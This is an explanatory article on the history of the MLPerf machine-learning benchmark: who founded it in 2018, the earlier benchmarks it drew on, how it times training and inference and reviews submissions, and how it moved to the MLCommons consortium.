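# The founders of MLPerf and the growth of MLCommons

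## How MLPerf was founded in 2018, and by whom

MLPerf is a benchmark suite for machine learning, a fixed set of tasks and rules that lets people compare the speed of computer systems. Researchers from Baidu, Google, Harvard, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley started it in 2018. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, has run it since December 2020.

The suite covers training and inference. Training means adjusting a model's parameters on data until it performs a task well enough. Inference means running a trained model to get outputs, such as a label for a photograph. Both consist largely of the same few mathematical operations. Many companies make accelerators, which are chips built or adapted for these operations, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The simplest measure of an accelerator's speed is throughput, the number of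 data samples a system processes per second.

### Why nobody could compare the new chips

In 2017, buyers had a growing range of accelerators but no sound way to choose among them. Google had its TPU and Microsoft had Project BrainWave. The conference abstract *MLPerf* (Young, 2018) described "a huge number of startups" working on chips for training and inference. By 2019, at least 40 hardware companies were developing new AI processors, according to *Setting the standard for Machine Learning*, an interview on the Harvard SEAS website.

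Vendors published numbers, but in a December 2018 talk, *The Vision Behind MLPerf*, Janapa Reddi judged that the field was comparing hardware "surprisingly badly". A vendor might report the throughput of a single model on synthetic data and ignore the model's accuracy. Others could rarely reproduce the figure. Everyone reported results for "ResNet-50", an image-recognition network, but the name doesn't specify precisely what to run, so two companies could report ResNet-50 results after running different things.

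A benchmark that ignores accuracy can mislead because a system can increase its throughput in ways that reduce accuracy. During training, a program updates the model's parameters after each small batch of examples. Larger batches or less precise numbers let a chip process more examples per second. Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* that either change can also slow learning or prevent the model from ever reaching the same accuracy on data it has not seen. The chip with the higher throughput may therefore take longer to produce a usable model.

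MLPerf's founders closely followed the example of SPEC, a benchmark for ordinary processors. In *A Benchmark for Machine Learning from an Academic/Industry Cooperative*, a set of slides from June 2018, Goyal, Narang and colleagues list the older ways of rating a computer: mixes of instructions, synthetic programs such as Whetstone and Dhrystone, toy programs such as Quicksort, and kernels, which are short pieces of numerical code. In 1988 a consortium of computing companies introduced SPEC, originally the System Performance Evaluation Cooperative, which instead tested processors on a suite of whole applications. Universities could join at modest cost. The members regularly revised the suite, with six versions between 1989 and 2017, and the cooperative became a non-profit corporation. MLPerf's founders likewise called their project an "academic-industry cooperative" and planned from the start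 to hand version 1.0 to an independent organisation.

They also hoped MLPerf would have effects similar to SPEC's. According to the launch press release on the MLCommons site, processor performance improved by a factor of 1.6 a year for the 15 years after SPEC appeared. That compounds to more than a thousandfold. It is unclear how much of the improvement SPEC caused. Janapa Reddi's slide on the "Golden Age of microprocessors" includes the words "Coincides with (caused?)". According to an essay on the blog Computer Architecture Today, correlation and causation are hard to separate here, but common metrics probably helped. SPEC's more modest benefits are easier to believe. It settled arguments between vendors and among their engineers, and machine learning had nothing that did the same.

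### The four earlier benchmarks

Four groups had already tried to benchmark machine learning, and the founders set out to combine what they had learned.

Baidu released DeepBench in September 2016, and Greg Diamos and Sharan Narang of its Silicon Valley AI Lab announced it at an O'Reilly AI conference. "The first step in improving performance is to measure it," Diamos said there, according to insideHPC's *Baidu Research Announces DeepBench Open Source Deep Learning Benchmark* (2016). DeepBench timed the basic operations of neural networks: matrix multiplications, convolutions (the filtering step in image networks), recurrent layers (which handle sequences such as speech) and all-reduce (the exchange that keeps copies of a model on several processors synchronized). Its results already showed the problem with rating a chip by one number. In the sample results in Narang's *DeepBench* (2016),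 the same Nvidia GPU ran matrix multiplications at 2.87 to 5.94 trillion operations a second, depending on the matrices.

DeepBench took few resources to run, and it separated differences in hardware from differences in training method. But Narang wrote that it could not measure the time to train an entire model. It also assumed accuracy without testing it, which was fairly safe in 2016, when the training operations all used 32-bit numbers. A year later, *An update to DeepBench with a focus on deep learning inference* (Narang and Diamos, 2017) added inference and allowed 16-bit multiplication in training, because in Baidu's experience 16 bits were enough for large models. Timing individual operations cannot show whether 16 bits are enough for someone else's model.

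Harvard's Fathom, from August 2016, used whole models. In *Fathom*, Adolf, Rama and colleagues (2016) surveyed 16 recent papers on deep-learning hardware and found that nearly half tested the same network, the 2012 image classifier AlexNet. None of the papers dealt with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. So the Harvard group assembled eight varied models, including a translator, Baidu's Deep Speech recogniser and DeepMind's Atari player, and wrote them all in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. Three of the five authors, Gu-Yeon Wei, David Brooks and Brandon Reagen, later worked on MLPerf. Fathom was a tool for seeing where the computing time went. It measured speed but not the quality of the trained model, and it soon became outdated. By June 2018, Goyal and colleagues noted that models had "drastically changed" since 2015.

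*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) groups Google's TensorFlow benchmarks with Fathom, as reference versions of complete models that measured throughput but not accuracy. *GenAI for Systems*, a 2026 review, adds that fixed models gave nobody a reason to try better algorithms. In his talk, Janapa Reddi describes these benchmarks as the experience Google brought to the founding group, but he does not say which Google engineers had worked on them.

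DAWNBench, a contest from Stanford's DAWN project, measured how long a system took to train a model to a fixed accuracy. Stanford DAWN's announcement, *Introducing DAWNBench* (2017), gave an example of what existing measures left open. One published technique had sped up training 3.1 times on a small data set of handwritten digits, and 8-bit arithmetic had sped it up 3 times. It was unclear whether combining them would speed up training 9.3 times, or how accuracy would change. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images, DAWNBench set a target of 93% "top-5" accuracy, meaning that the correct label had to be among the model's five best guesses for 93% of images. The organisers also recorded the cost of training on public cloud services, and the speed and cost of inference. *DAWNBench*, by Coleman, Narayanan and eight colleagues, including Peter Bailis and Matei Zaharia, introduced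 the contest.

Entrants to Stanford DAWN's contest could change almost anything, including the model. This encouraged new ideas but made the contest a poor test of hardware. On the April 2018 leaderboard, the fastest ImageNet entry took 30 minutes 43 seconds, using a ResNet-50 model on half of a "pod" of Google's TPUs. The runner-up took 1 hour 6 minutes, using AmoebaNet-D on a quarter of a pod. Because the two entries differed in both model and amount of hardware, their times didn't show how much each contributed to the gap. Some entries were also unreliable. When Coleman and colleagues reran the top entries five times each, one from the group fast.ai reached the target only three times.

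According to the launch press release, MLPerf borrowed the suite of programs from SPEC, the coverage of software in real production use from DeepBench, and the time-to-accuracy metric from DAWNBench. It took the idea of having one division for comparisons and another for innovation from SORT, an older benchmark. The release does not list Fathom among these sources, though Goyal and colleagues credit it with showing how broad a suite could be.

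### The meetings and the launch, February to May 2018

MLCommons's timeline dates the initial meetings to February 2018. Peter Mattson, Naveen Kumar and Cliff Young of Google later described what was probably one of them in Google's *From MLPerf to MLCommons* (2020). They had brought people who had published work on benchmarking machine learning to a conference room and proposed an industry standard. By their account, everyone had doubts, because standards are hard to create even under the best conditions and this one had to cover a poorly understood random process on extremely diverse hardware and software. The group agreed to try anyway.

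DAWNBench's first round closed in April. Stanford DAWN's post on the results, *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, told readers to watch the O'Reilly AI conference in New York on 2 May, where David Patterson, Diamos, Young, Mattson, Bailis and Wei presented MLPerf in a 40-minute session. The programme entry, Patterson, Diamos and colleagues' *MLPerf* (2018), describes a "seed proposal" from four teams at two universities and two companies, which they planned to widen quickly. The group released the benchmark the same day, with backing from the founding institutions, AMD, Intel, the startups SambaNova and Wave Computing, and researchers at the universities of Minnesota and Toronto. The first version had seven training tasks, according to *MLPerf*, an announcement from the computer-architecture society SIGARCH. Results were due on 31 July, but the deadline slipped to November.

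The five institutions that MLCommons now names include Berkeley, which is not among the four teams. Young's abstract from autumn 2018 and Merritt's launch-day report, *AI Gets New Benchmark* (2018), both trace the project's start to Baidu, Google, Harvard and Stanford, while the June 2018 slides list all five institutions. The most likely explanation is that the four teams were the ones that already had their own benchmarks, and that Berkeley joined through Patterson, who was then also working at Google.

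On 17 May the project held a wider meeting at the Stanford Faculty Club. The date comes from the calendar of Paulius Micikevicius, an Nvidia engineer, who looked it up when participants tried to piece together the early history in Kanter's *History* (2023), an email thread about a lost group photograph. Their memories differed:

- Micikevicius thought this was the first meeting after a small "incubation" effort by Baidu, Google, Stanford and "maybe Harvard".
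- David Kanter, by then executive director of MLCommons, called it the second meeting, after one with six or seven organisations.
- Anton Lokhmotov, another early participant, believed there had been a meeting in April, before the announcement, and asked whether the first official one was on 13 September.
- Patterson thought the New York session on 2 May was the first public event.

The accounts differ mostly over what counts as a first meeting. In a talk from the same year, Janapa Reddi put the "first general meeting" in May, which fits the calendar entry. It is less clear when MLPerf began. When MLCommons launched in December 2020, Cheng, Cunniff and colleagues wrote to its members that MLPerf had begun "three years ago", which taken literally means late 2017. In a post the same day, Google gave the date as "almost three years ago" and "early in 2018". February 2018 is the earliest date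 supported by a specific record.

### Who counts as a founder

Three dated lists offer evidence of who founded MLPerf. The first is the line-up of speakers on 2 May 2018. The second, in the June 2018 slides, names 19 contributors from the five institutions. The third, a slide in Mattson's (2019) conference talk *ML Benchmark Design Challenges*, names six people under the heading "Founding leads". Mattson gave the talk as MLPerf's general chair.

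| Person | Affiliation in 2018 | Speaker, May 2018 | Contributor, June 2018 | Founding lead, 2019 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Bailis | Stanford | yes | yes | yes |
| Greg Diamos | Baidu | yes | yes | yes |
| Peter Mattson | Google | yes | yes | yes |
| David Patterson | UC Berkeley and Google | yes | yes | yes |
| Gu-Yeon Wei | Harvard | yes | yes | yes |
| Matei Zaharia | Stanford | no | yes | yes |
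| Cliff Young | Google | yes | yes | no |

The 2019 list is the best evidence of who led the founding because it is the only one written to identify the leaders, though Mattson, one of the six people on it, made that judgement a year later. Five of the six appear on all three lists. The sixth, Zaharia, did not speak in New York but was a contributor by June. Mattson did not count Young among the leads, but Young clearly took part in the founding. Young spoke at the launch, was a contributor in June, and was one of the three who wrote in 2020 that "we gathered" the original group. Others on the June list also did much of the early work, including Narang from DeepBench, Reagen from Fathom, and Cody Coleman, Daniel Kang and Deepak Narayanan from DAWNBench.

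There is no sign that the six leads formed an official steering group, so the term is at most an informal name for them. In June 2018 the project had working groups, which are committees of members that write and maintain the rules, and in December Janapa Reddi still listed "getting to governance" as something to do. Mattson's 2019 slide lists a general chair, founding leads, and chairs for training and inference. The programme for the SC19 conference that year mentions a senior member of "the MLPerf committee" but doesn't list the committee's members or powers.

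Mattson has the strongest claim to have begun the project. According to the programme for the New York session, Mattson "originated and coordinates" MLPerf. A version of MLCommons' *Leadership* page uses the word "founded", but Google's 2020 post uses "co-founding". Before joining Google Brain, Google's AI research team, Mattson led a programming-systems group at Nvidia Research and ran software infrastructure at Stream Processors Inc.

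Patterson brought experience in processor benchmarking. A professor emeritus at Berkeley and a distinguished engineer at Google, Patterson had helped develop RISC, the simplified processor design. Patterson and John Hennessy wrote a standard textbook on computer architecture and shared the Turing Award. Janapa Reddi told Harvard SEAS that Patterson often argued that SPEC had led to a golden age of processor design. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* lists Patterson's affiliations as Google and Berkeley.

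Young was one of the TPU's designers and had earlier built special-purpose supercomputers for molecular dynamics at D. E. Shaw Research. Young's documented role in 2018 was presenting the project, in New York and in a keynote that autumn. As a TPU designer helping to write a test that would rank TPUs against their rivals, Young had an obvious interest in the outcome, and other companies had reason to want a say in the rules.

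Diamos led computer systems research at Baidu's Silicon Valley lab and had worked at Nvidia on the design of its Volta GPU. During a doctorate at Georgia Tech, Diamos had developed GPU Ocelot, a compiler that let GPU programs run on ordinary processors. Diamos was therefore used to moving the same computation between different kinds of chip, which DeepBench also had to do.

Wei, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at Harvard, designed energy-efficient accelerators for neural networks, including a chip to control the university's insect-sized RoboBees. Fathom had given hardware designers like him a way to find out which models a new chip should handle.

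The two Stanford leads came from the DAWN project. Bailis was an assistant professor who worked on systems for processing large amounts of data and had won a dissertation award in database research. Zaharia worked on the performance of machine-learning systems and was the last-named author on both DAWNBench papers. The Stanford DAWN team later wrote in *Ending Rolling Submissions for DAWNBench* that it had "helped create MLPerf" from its experience with DAWNBench, and it closed the contest to new entries in March 2020.

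Vijay Janapa Reddi, whose December 2018 talk is one of the fullest early accounts of the project, is on none of the three lists. Janapa Reddi, a specialist in computer architecture and mobile systems, left the University of Texas at Austin to become an associate professor at Harvard, a post that began in 2019 according to Janapa Reddi's CV. On Mattson's 2019 slide, Janapa Reddi is one of seven chairs for inference, a part of the suite that the group first proposed in June 2018, after the launch.

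## How the founders decided to measure training

MLPerf rates a training system by its time to train, the wall-clock time it needs to bring a model to a fixed accuracy or similar quality score. The founders took this measure from DAWNBench, but they needed much tighter rules to compare hardware.

### Why they rejected throughput

Throughput is cheap to measure because nobody has to finish training the model. But it leaves out how many examples the model must see. An epoch is one pass through the whole training data set, and time to train depends on both quantities:

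time to train = (epochs needed × examples per epoch) ÷ throughput

Less precise numbers and larger batches can raise both throughput and the number of epochs needed. The 2019 paper *MLPerf Training Benchmark* reports that ResNet-50 needed about 64 epochs to reach its target with batches of about 4,000 images. With batches of about 16,000, it could need more than 80 epochs, or roughly 30% more computation.

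Suppose the larger batches raise a system's throughput by half, from 100,000 to 150,000 images a second. On ImageNet's 1.2 million images, 64 epochs at the lower rate take 12.8 minutes. Processing 30% more images at the higher rate takes 11.1 minutes. The 50% gain in throughput therefore makes training only about 15% faster (1.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.15). If throughput had risen by less than 30%, training would have taken longer than before.

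In 2019 Mattson described time to train as expensive to measure and highly variable, but called it the "least bad choice". Time to train also reflects the whole system, and Kanter (2021), in *Challenges and Directions in ML System Performance*, lists the training algorithm, software, processors and network among the factors that affect a result. Kanter advised against comparing the speed per chip of an 8-processor system with that of a 4,000-processor one, because efficiency falls as systems grow.

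### When the clock runs

The timing rule in the 2019 paper works as follows:

1. The submitter, meaning the organisation entering the result, starts the machines and converts the data set into whatever format suits them. Neither step counts.
2. The submitter's program creates the model. MLPerf leaves out up to 20 minutes of this work.
3. The clock starts when the program first reads the training data.
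4. The program trains the model and periodically tests it on separate validation data.
5. The clock stops when the model reaches the quality target on the validation data.

Mattson and colleagues excluded start-up time because it depends on a cluster's configuration and state. They excluded model creation because it takes a disproportionate share of the time when a big system trains on a small benchmark data set, and reformatting because any compulsory format would favour some systems over others.

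In the first round of results, v0.5, the measured time included start-up. MLPerf excluded it in the second round, v0.6, according to its announcement in HPCwire (2019). The organisers argued that people normally use large systems on much bigger data sets, so start-up is a small part of a real job. NVIDIA reported that its largest first-round systems finished all but one of their tests in under seven minutes, so one minute of start-up would have been at least a seventh of the time in those tests. Excluding start-up suits buyers who plan long training runs, but it makes the results less informative for a laboratory that runs many short experiments and waits for the machines to start each time.

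### Averaging out chance

Training time varies between runs of the same program on the same machine because training starts from random parameter values and small rounding differences can alter its course. Coleman and colleagues measured this variation in entries to DAWNBench and MLPerf. For selected large systems, the time per epoch varied by less than 3% relative to its average, while the number of epochs needed to reach the target varied up to 45 times as much. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from how quickly the model learned rather than from the hardware.

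MLPerf required five runs for vision tasks and ten for the others. It dropped the fastest and slowest runs and averaged the rest. If five runs take 10.0, 10.2, 10.4, 10.6 and 12.0 minutes, the result is the average of the middle three, 10.4 minutes. A plain average would be 10.64, because of the one slow run.

In June 2018 the founders planned to report the median of five runs, which is also 10.4 in this example. The two methods differ more with ten runs, where the median is the average of the middle two and MLPerf's average uses eight. It is unclear when the organisers switched to the average. Janapa Reddi still listed the median in December 2018, in wording close to that of the June slides.

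More runs would give steadier results, but halving the random error takes about four times as many. Mattson said the organisers had "settled for high margins of error". For vision tasks, they aimed for 90% of results from the same system to fall within 5%. MLCommons' results page, *MLPerf Training*, still gives very rough margins of 2.5% either way for imaging tasks and 5% for the rest, so a lead of two or three per cent may be due to chance.

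The number of runs now depends more on the task. By v3.0, according to Dell Technologies, MLPerf required 40 runs for medical image segmentation but only three for a large language model, presumably because each run is so expensive. After the fastest and slowest are dropped, only one of those three runs counts toward the result.

### What submitters may change

Different chips need different software, so MLPerf does not use the simplest fair test, which would have every system run the same program. For each task, it publishes a reference implementation, which is code that defines the model and the training procedure, and lets submitters rewrite it for their own machines. Mattson called this a "temporary solution" in 2019, but submitters still work this way.

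Entries in the closed division must be mathematically equivalent to the reference, which means the rewritten program has to do the same calculations, apart from floating-point differences and a list of approved minor exceptions. According to Kanter, submitters may change the batch size, the precision of the numbers and the padding that makes inputs the same length. They may not change the number of layers or the random ordering of the data.

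In the open division, submitters may change the model or the training method but must keep the data set and the quality measure. Goyal and colleagues hoped that this would encourage new ideas and stop the closed division from stagnating. The open division had little effect at first. Its first entry came in the second round and used the same model as the closed division. In 2020 Mattson and colleagues were still asking for open entries.

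Even in the closed division, submitters have to adjust some hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. A larger system usually works with larger batches, which need a different learning rate. Finding good values can take many full training runs, so without limits, a company could win because it had paid for a longer search, even if its hardware was no better.

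MLPerf therefore listed the hyperparameters that submitters could tune for each task and restricted their values. In the early rules, submitters could tune only the batch size and the learning-rate schedule for ResNet-50. For GNMT, one of the two translation models, the list had six items.

The founders also allowed "hyperparameter borrowing". Once everyone has submitted, submitters can see one another's code. A company that finds better settings in a rival's entry can copy them, rerun the benchmark and replace its result. Mattson and colleagues reported that settings were "surprisingly portable" between systems of similar size. The owner of an unusually large system may therefore have nobody to borrow from. A borrower also needs enough machine time to repeat the runs before the review ends.

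Even with limits on tuning, models learned at different rates. Mattson and colleagues found that software frameworks differed in their optimizers, the procedures that update a model's parameters, and that these differences affected learning. By 2021 MLPerf had standardised its definitions of optimizers and hyperparameters, according to Kanter. It had also added "reference convergence points", which record how many epochs the reference implementation needs with particular settings.

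If an entry needs fewer epochs than the reference with the same hyperparameters, MLCommons now lengthens its time to match the expected number of epochs. A ten-minute result that took 2% fewer epochs would count as about 10.2 minutes. An entry that needs far fewer epochs can fail the check altogether. The GitHub user psyhtest reported such a failure for a language model in *Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs*. The reference needed 215,040 training samples on average, and the check allowed no fewer than about 206,333. The submission needed 180,576, or 16% fewer than the reference. One proposed remedy was to change the settings so that the model learned more slowly.

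This correction makes results in the closed division a closer measure of throughput, because an entry can no longer gain much by training in fewer epochs than another with the same settings. The extra epochs needed for large batches still count, because the reference also needs more epochs at those sizes.

### Review by competitors

MLPerf relies on submitters to check one another's work. Under its later submission rules, each submitter must review at least one other entry. Objectors must identify the offending lines of code and the rule they break. The review committee tries to reach "grudging consensus", and if it fails, each submitting organisation has one vote. Companies may vote on objections to their own entries because their competitors sit on the committee too.

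Competitors have the expertise to find a violation and a strong reason to look for one. But the committee keeps its deliberations confidential, so outsiders cannot see which entries were in dispute or how the companies voted. They can still check the outcome because MLPerf publishes the code and logs with the results.

MLPerf also sorts results by whether customers can get the system. According to MLCommons, the first round had separate categories for systems in the cloud and on a customer's premises. "Preview" covered systems due to become available by the next round, and "research" covered experimental systems or those larger than anything publicly available. MLCommons now groups cloud and on-premises systems as "available" and calls the research category "research, development, or internal".

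These categories make it harder for a vendor to advertise a chip that nobody can buy. Under the later rules, an available system must have a price and at least one outside customer. A submitter must re-enter a preview system as an available one, normally in the first round at least 140 days later. If the submitter does not, or the system performs worse, MLPerf marks the preview result invalid.

### From the June 2018 plan to the first results

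Both the June 2018 plan and v0.5 had seven tasks, but two of them changed.

| Task | Model in the June plan | Model in v0.5 | Quality target in v0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | ResNet | ResNet-50 | 74.9% of images correct |
| Object detection and outlining | Mask R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | 37.7 for boxes, 33.9 for outlines |
| Lighter object detection | none | SSD | 21.2 |
| Translation | Transformer | Transformer | 25.0 |
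| Translation with a recurrent model | none | GNMT | 21.8 |
| Recommendation | NCF | NCF | 0.635 |
| Playing Go | Mini-go | MiniGo | 40% of moves predicted |
| Speech recognition | Deep Speech 2 | none | none |
| Sentiment analysis | Seq-CNN | none | none |

The translation targets are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations. The detection targets are precision scores for locating objects. The recommendation target is how often the right film is among the model's top ten suggestions.

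The founders left no detailed explanation of the two changes. Mattson said that the choice of tasks also depended on "availability of data and readiness of code", and described the approach as "Good now > perfect". Speech recognition may not have been ready. Janapa Reddi still listed it in December 2018, with an asterisk, and it returned in v1.0, in 2021, with a different model. MLCommons's later list of tasks does not include sentiment analysis.

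The additions widened the suite's range of models but narrowed its range of uses. GNMT processes a sentence in sequence, while a Transformer uses a mechanism called attention to relate its words to one another, so the two load a chip differently. But five of the seven tasks now involved vision or translation, and none involved sound. In the second round, MLPerf also suspended the recommendation task until it had a larger data set and model, which left only four of the seven tasks from the June plan in use.

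The founders had also planned to require submitters using a public cloud to report the cost of training, and those using their own machines to report power use, but the first results included neither figure. The Next Platform's *Reading Between the MLPerf Lines* therefore had to use its own price estimates, such as about $400,000 for an Nvidia DGX-2, to judge which system was better value.

Without such figures, a large and wasteful system can look better than a small, efficient one. MLPerf did publish the number of chips, but this is a poor substitute. Mattson gave an invented example in which one system trains ResNet in 10 minutes with one chip and 1,200 watts, while another takes 8 minutes with four chips and 400 watts. The first uses less chip time (10 chip-minutes against 32) but, if the power figures are for whole systems, almost four times as much energy (200 watt-hours against 53).

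MLPerf added power measurement to the training suite in its v4.0 round (AIwire, 2024), six years after the June plan. Submitters and buyers can still calculate costs themselves, but MLCommons does not treat their figures as official results.

### The dispute over a single score

In June 2018 the founders also wanted to give each system a single score. They planned to divide its time on each task by the reference implementation's time on baseline hardware, then take the geometric mean of the ratios (for two tasks, the square root of the ratios' product). Goyal and colleagues argued that a single score would be a concise guide to "general purpose ML" performance and would encourage the field to improve on all the tasks.

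The organisers kept only the first step. In v0.5 they published each training time along with a score relative to unoptimised reference code on one Nvidia P100 GPU. Nvidia explained that this gave the tasks scores of similar size, even though some take much longer than others. There was no overall score.

By 2019 Mattson accepted that a single score would be easy to communicate, and that if people were going to combine results anyway, it would be better to do so consistently. But a single score would oversimplify, and users care about different tasks. He illustrated the choice with two imaginary systems, where a lower time is a better score. Foo takes 3 minutes on ResNet and 4 on GNMT, while Bar takes 1 minute on ResNet and 6 on GNMT.

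| How the times are combined | Foo | Bar | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 3.5 | 2.4 | Bar |
| Geometric mean, three-quarters of the weight on GNMT | 3.7 | 3.8 | Foo |
| Ordinary average, equal weights | 3.5 | 3.5 | neither |

Mattson's slide gives only the equally weighted geometric means. The other rows show how the result depends on the formula. With an ordinary average, the systems tie. With a geometric mean, Bar wins unless GNMT has more than about 73% of the weight. Measuring the hardware can't settle which weights are right, because that depends on what a company uses the systems for. A company that mostly translates text might reasonably give GNMT that much weight, while one that mostly sorts photographs would not.

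Missing results were a more practical problem, because under the June plan only submitters that entered every category would get a summary score. In the first round Nvidia entered six of the seven tasks. It skipped Go because much of that benchmark ran on ordinary processors, which limited how much GPUs could speed it up. Nvidia, one of the main suppliers of training hardware, would therefore have had no summary score. Averaging only the tasks each company chose to enter would have been worse, because companies could have left out their weakest results.

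MLPerf let its users decide whether to combine results into a single score, and Mattson recommended a weighted geometric mean to those who wanted one. The policy has hardly changed. Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, anyone may publish a combined score if they explain how they calculated it, but they may not present it as an official MLPerf result.

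## From a volunteer project to MLCommons

MLPerf's volunteers proposed an inference suite in June 2018, a month after the first general meeting, and launched it in June 2019. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Janapa Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) cited estimates that over 100 companies were working on inference chips, compared with about 20 working on training chips. More than 200 engineers and other practitioners contributed to the new suite. Eighteen months after its launch, the project's leaders moved all of MLPerf into a non-profit organisation, MLCommons.

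### How MLPerf measures inference

Mattson listed seven chairs for inference in 2019: Christine Cheng and Hanlin Tang of Intel, Carole-Jean Wu of Facebook, Guenther Schmuelling of Microsoft, Bing Yu of MediaTek, Janapa Reddi of Harvard, and David Kanter, who had consulted for chip companies. In a press release from MLCommons (2021), Kanter credited Cheng with starting the benchmark. Janapa Reddi presented the plans in December 2018 and was first author of the paper on the suite.

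In December 2018 the group was considering nine tasks for data centres and eight for "edge" devices such as phones and cars. It launched with only three: image classification, object detection and translation. The first two each had a heavy and a light model, for five models in all. The dropped tasks included language modelling, which Diamos was preparing. Janapa Reddi and colleagues wrote that they had limited resources, and they had already committed to testing each model in four scenarios.

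The organisers chose the scenarios after surveying MLPerf's members, both vendors and customers. In each scenario, a system receives queries, which are requests to run the model on one or more inputs. Latency is the time it takes to answer a query.

| Scenario | Typical use | How queries arrive | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single stream | a phone app that labels what the camera sees | one at a time, each after the last answer | latency that 90% of queries do not exceed |
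| Multiple stream | driver assistance with several cameras | a group of inputs at fixed intervals | number of streams handled within the latency limit |
| Server | a translation website | one at a time, at random moments | queries per second within the latency limit |
| Offline | sorting a photo collection | all at once | inputs processed per second |

The same system can do well in one scenario and badly in another. Most chips work best on large batches of inputs. In the offline scenario all the inputs are available from the start, so large batches are easy to form. A server must answer at least 99% of ResNet-50 queries within 15 milliseconds, so it can't wait long to fill a batch. In the first results, ResNet-50 throughput was 3% to 35% lower in the server scenario than offline, depending on the system. For translation it was 39% to 55% lower, even with a looser limit of 250 milliseconds.

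MLPerf supplies the program that sends the queries and times the answers, called LoadGen. A test runs as follows:

1. LoadGen tells the system to load a set of inputs into memory. The system can also compile its software and reformat the inputs at this stage, and none of this counts towards the result.
2. The system signals that it is ready.
3. LoadGen sends queries in the pattern of the chosen scenario.
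4. The system runs the model and returns its outputs.
5. LoadGen records the times, calculates the result and reports whether the run was valid.

A separate run on the entire data set checks accuracy. A system could therefore give less accurate answers in the speed run than in the accuracy run. To detect this, one MLPerf audit test records a random sample of answers during a speed run and compares them with those from the accuracy run. Another repeats some inputs to see whether the system gets faster, which would suggest that it is reusing stored answers instead of running the model.

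The organisers used the same statistics as opinion pollsters to decide how many queries a test needs:

number of queries = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

Here p is the share of queries that must meet the latency limit, m is the margin of error, and z is 2.576 for 99% confidence. With p at 99% and a margin of 0.05 percentage points, the formula gives 262,742 queries, which MLPerf rounded up to 270,336. In the single-stream scenario it asked for only 1,024, so that phones and other small devices could finish quickly. By the same formula, the margin there is about 2.4 percentage points, so the latency reported for 90% of queries could really be the figure for 88% or 92%.

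Entries in the closed division had to start from the same trained parameters. Submitters could convert these to less precise numbers, a step called quantization, but could not retrain the model to recover lost accuracy. Most models had to keep 99% of the accuracy they had with 32-bit numbers, so ResNet-50's accuracy could fall from 76.46% to 75.70%. The ban on retraining helped companies without large machine-learning teams, but Janapa Reddi and colleagues acknowledged that it might not reflect how some companies deploy their models.

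In October 2019, 14 organisations submitted more than 600 measurements from over 30 systems, and MLPerf cleared 595 of them. The fastest system was about 10,000 times as fast as the slowest. Of the cleared results, 166 were in the closed division and 429 were in the open division, which had attracted almost no training entries. Reviewers found about 40 problems in roughly 180 closed-division entries, including missed accuracy targets and misread rules. Closed-division submitters preferred the easier scenarios, with 67 offline and 51 single-stream results but only 33 for servers and 15 for multiple streams. Buyers planning a web service therefore had about half as many results to compare as those processing stored files.

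The suite has since moved to much larger models. In *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, Kanter (2026) reported that a record 24 organisations submitted results to the round published that April. The round introduced five models, including the language model GPT-OSS 120B, a text-to-video generator and a recommendation model. It also included an "interactive" scenario with tighter latency limits for DeepSeek-R1. Nvidia, a major supplier, still helps write the tests used on its own products, and its engineers led or co-led the task forces for three of the five new models.

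### Why the founders wanted an independent body

The founders had planned since June 2018 to hand MLPerf to an independent organisation, as SPEC's members had done with their benchmark. One reason was neutrality. In 2019 the general chair worked for Google, and seven of the ten chairs for training and inference worked for companies that sold chips or cloud services. In slides prepared before the launch, MLCommons promised "dedicated and neutral staff" who would help MLPerf grow, make submission easier and "ensure longevity". Longevity mattered because machine-learning benchmarks soon go out of date, and volunteers with other jobs may not keep revising them.

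The change from a volunteer project to a consortium took more than two years. At the 2019 Hot Chips conference, Mattson announced that the group was creating MLCommons and invited companies to become founding members. The consortium launched on 3 December 2020.

Its plans went beyond MLPerf. In its post that day, Google described three aims:

- **Benchmarks.** MLCommons would keep measuring speed and also start to measure accuracy and the efficiency of algorithms.
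- **Public data sets.** Its first project was People's Speech, a collection of recordings meant to be more than ten times as large as any other public speech data set and to cover more languages and accents.
- **Shared practices.** A project called MLCube would package models in a standard way, so that people could run one another's work more easily.

The interest in data came partly from work on the benchmarks, which relied on whatever data was public. The object-detection test, for example, needed large images like those from a car's cameras. The organisers found no suitable public collection, so they enlarged smaller images.

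### Who runs MLCommons and who can submit

The founding board had representatives from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia, along with Janapa Reddi. A seven-member leadership team signed the launch email: Cheng, Ross Cunniff, Wu, Kanter, Mattson, Janapa Reddi and Weifeng Zhang of Alibaba. Mattson became president and Kanter executive director.

Mattson was the only one of MLPerf's six founding leads on this team. Of the five institutions that started MLPerf, Baidu, Stanford and Berkeley had nobody on the board. Four of the seven members, Cheng, Wu, Kanter and Janapa Reddi, had chaired the inference benchmark.

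MLCommons began with more than 50 founding members, including companies and academics. By June 2026 MLCommons counted more than 125 members and affiliates.

MLCommons reserves some board seats for particular kinds of member. In 2021 it added Jon Khazam of the British chip company Graphcore in a seat for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Peter Baldwin of Myrtle.ai in a seat for small companies, and James Goel of Qualcomm in a general seat. Janapa Reddi won the academic seat again in the elections that Kanter (2024) reported in *Congratulations and Welcome to our new WG Chairs and BoD members*. All four board members in that round kept their seats, for terms from 2024 to 2026.

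The working groups' chairs are also elected. The 2024 round filled 19 posts in 18 groups, and 12 of the winners worked for companies. MLCommons' policy gives each group two chairs, so the remaining posts probably come up in other years. The organisers' founding principles favour "grudging consensus over 51/49 votes", especially for big decisions.

The plan for the move to MLCommons restricted MLPerf submissions to members, though academics could join free. Working-group meetings and mailing lists also became members-only. This gave the groups a clearer legal footing, with bylaws and formal minutes, but closed discussions that had been open to volunteers. The organisers recognised that newer groups might suffer because many of their participants were not ready to join, and said they were looking for ways round this.

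### From phones to supercomputers

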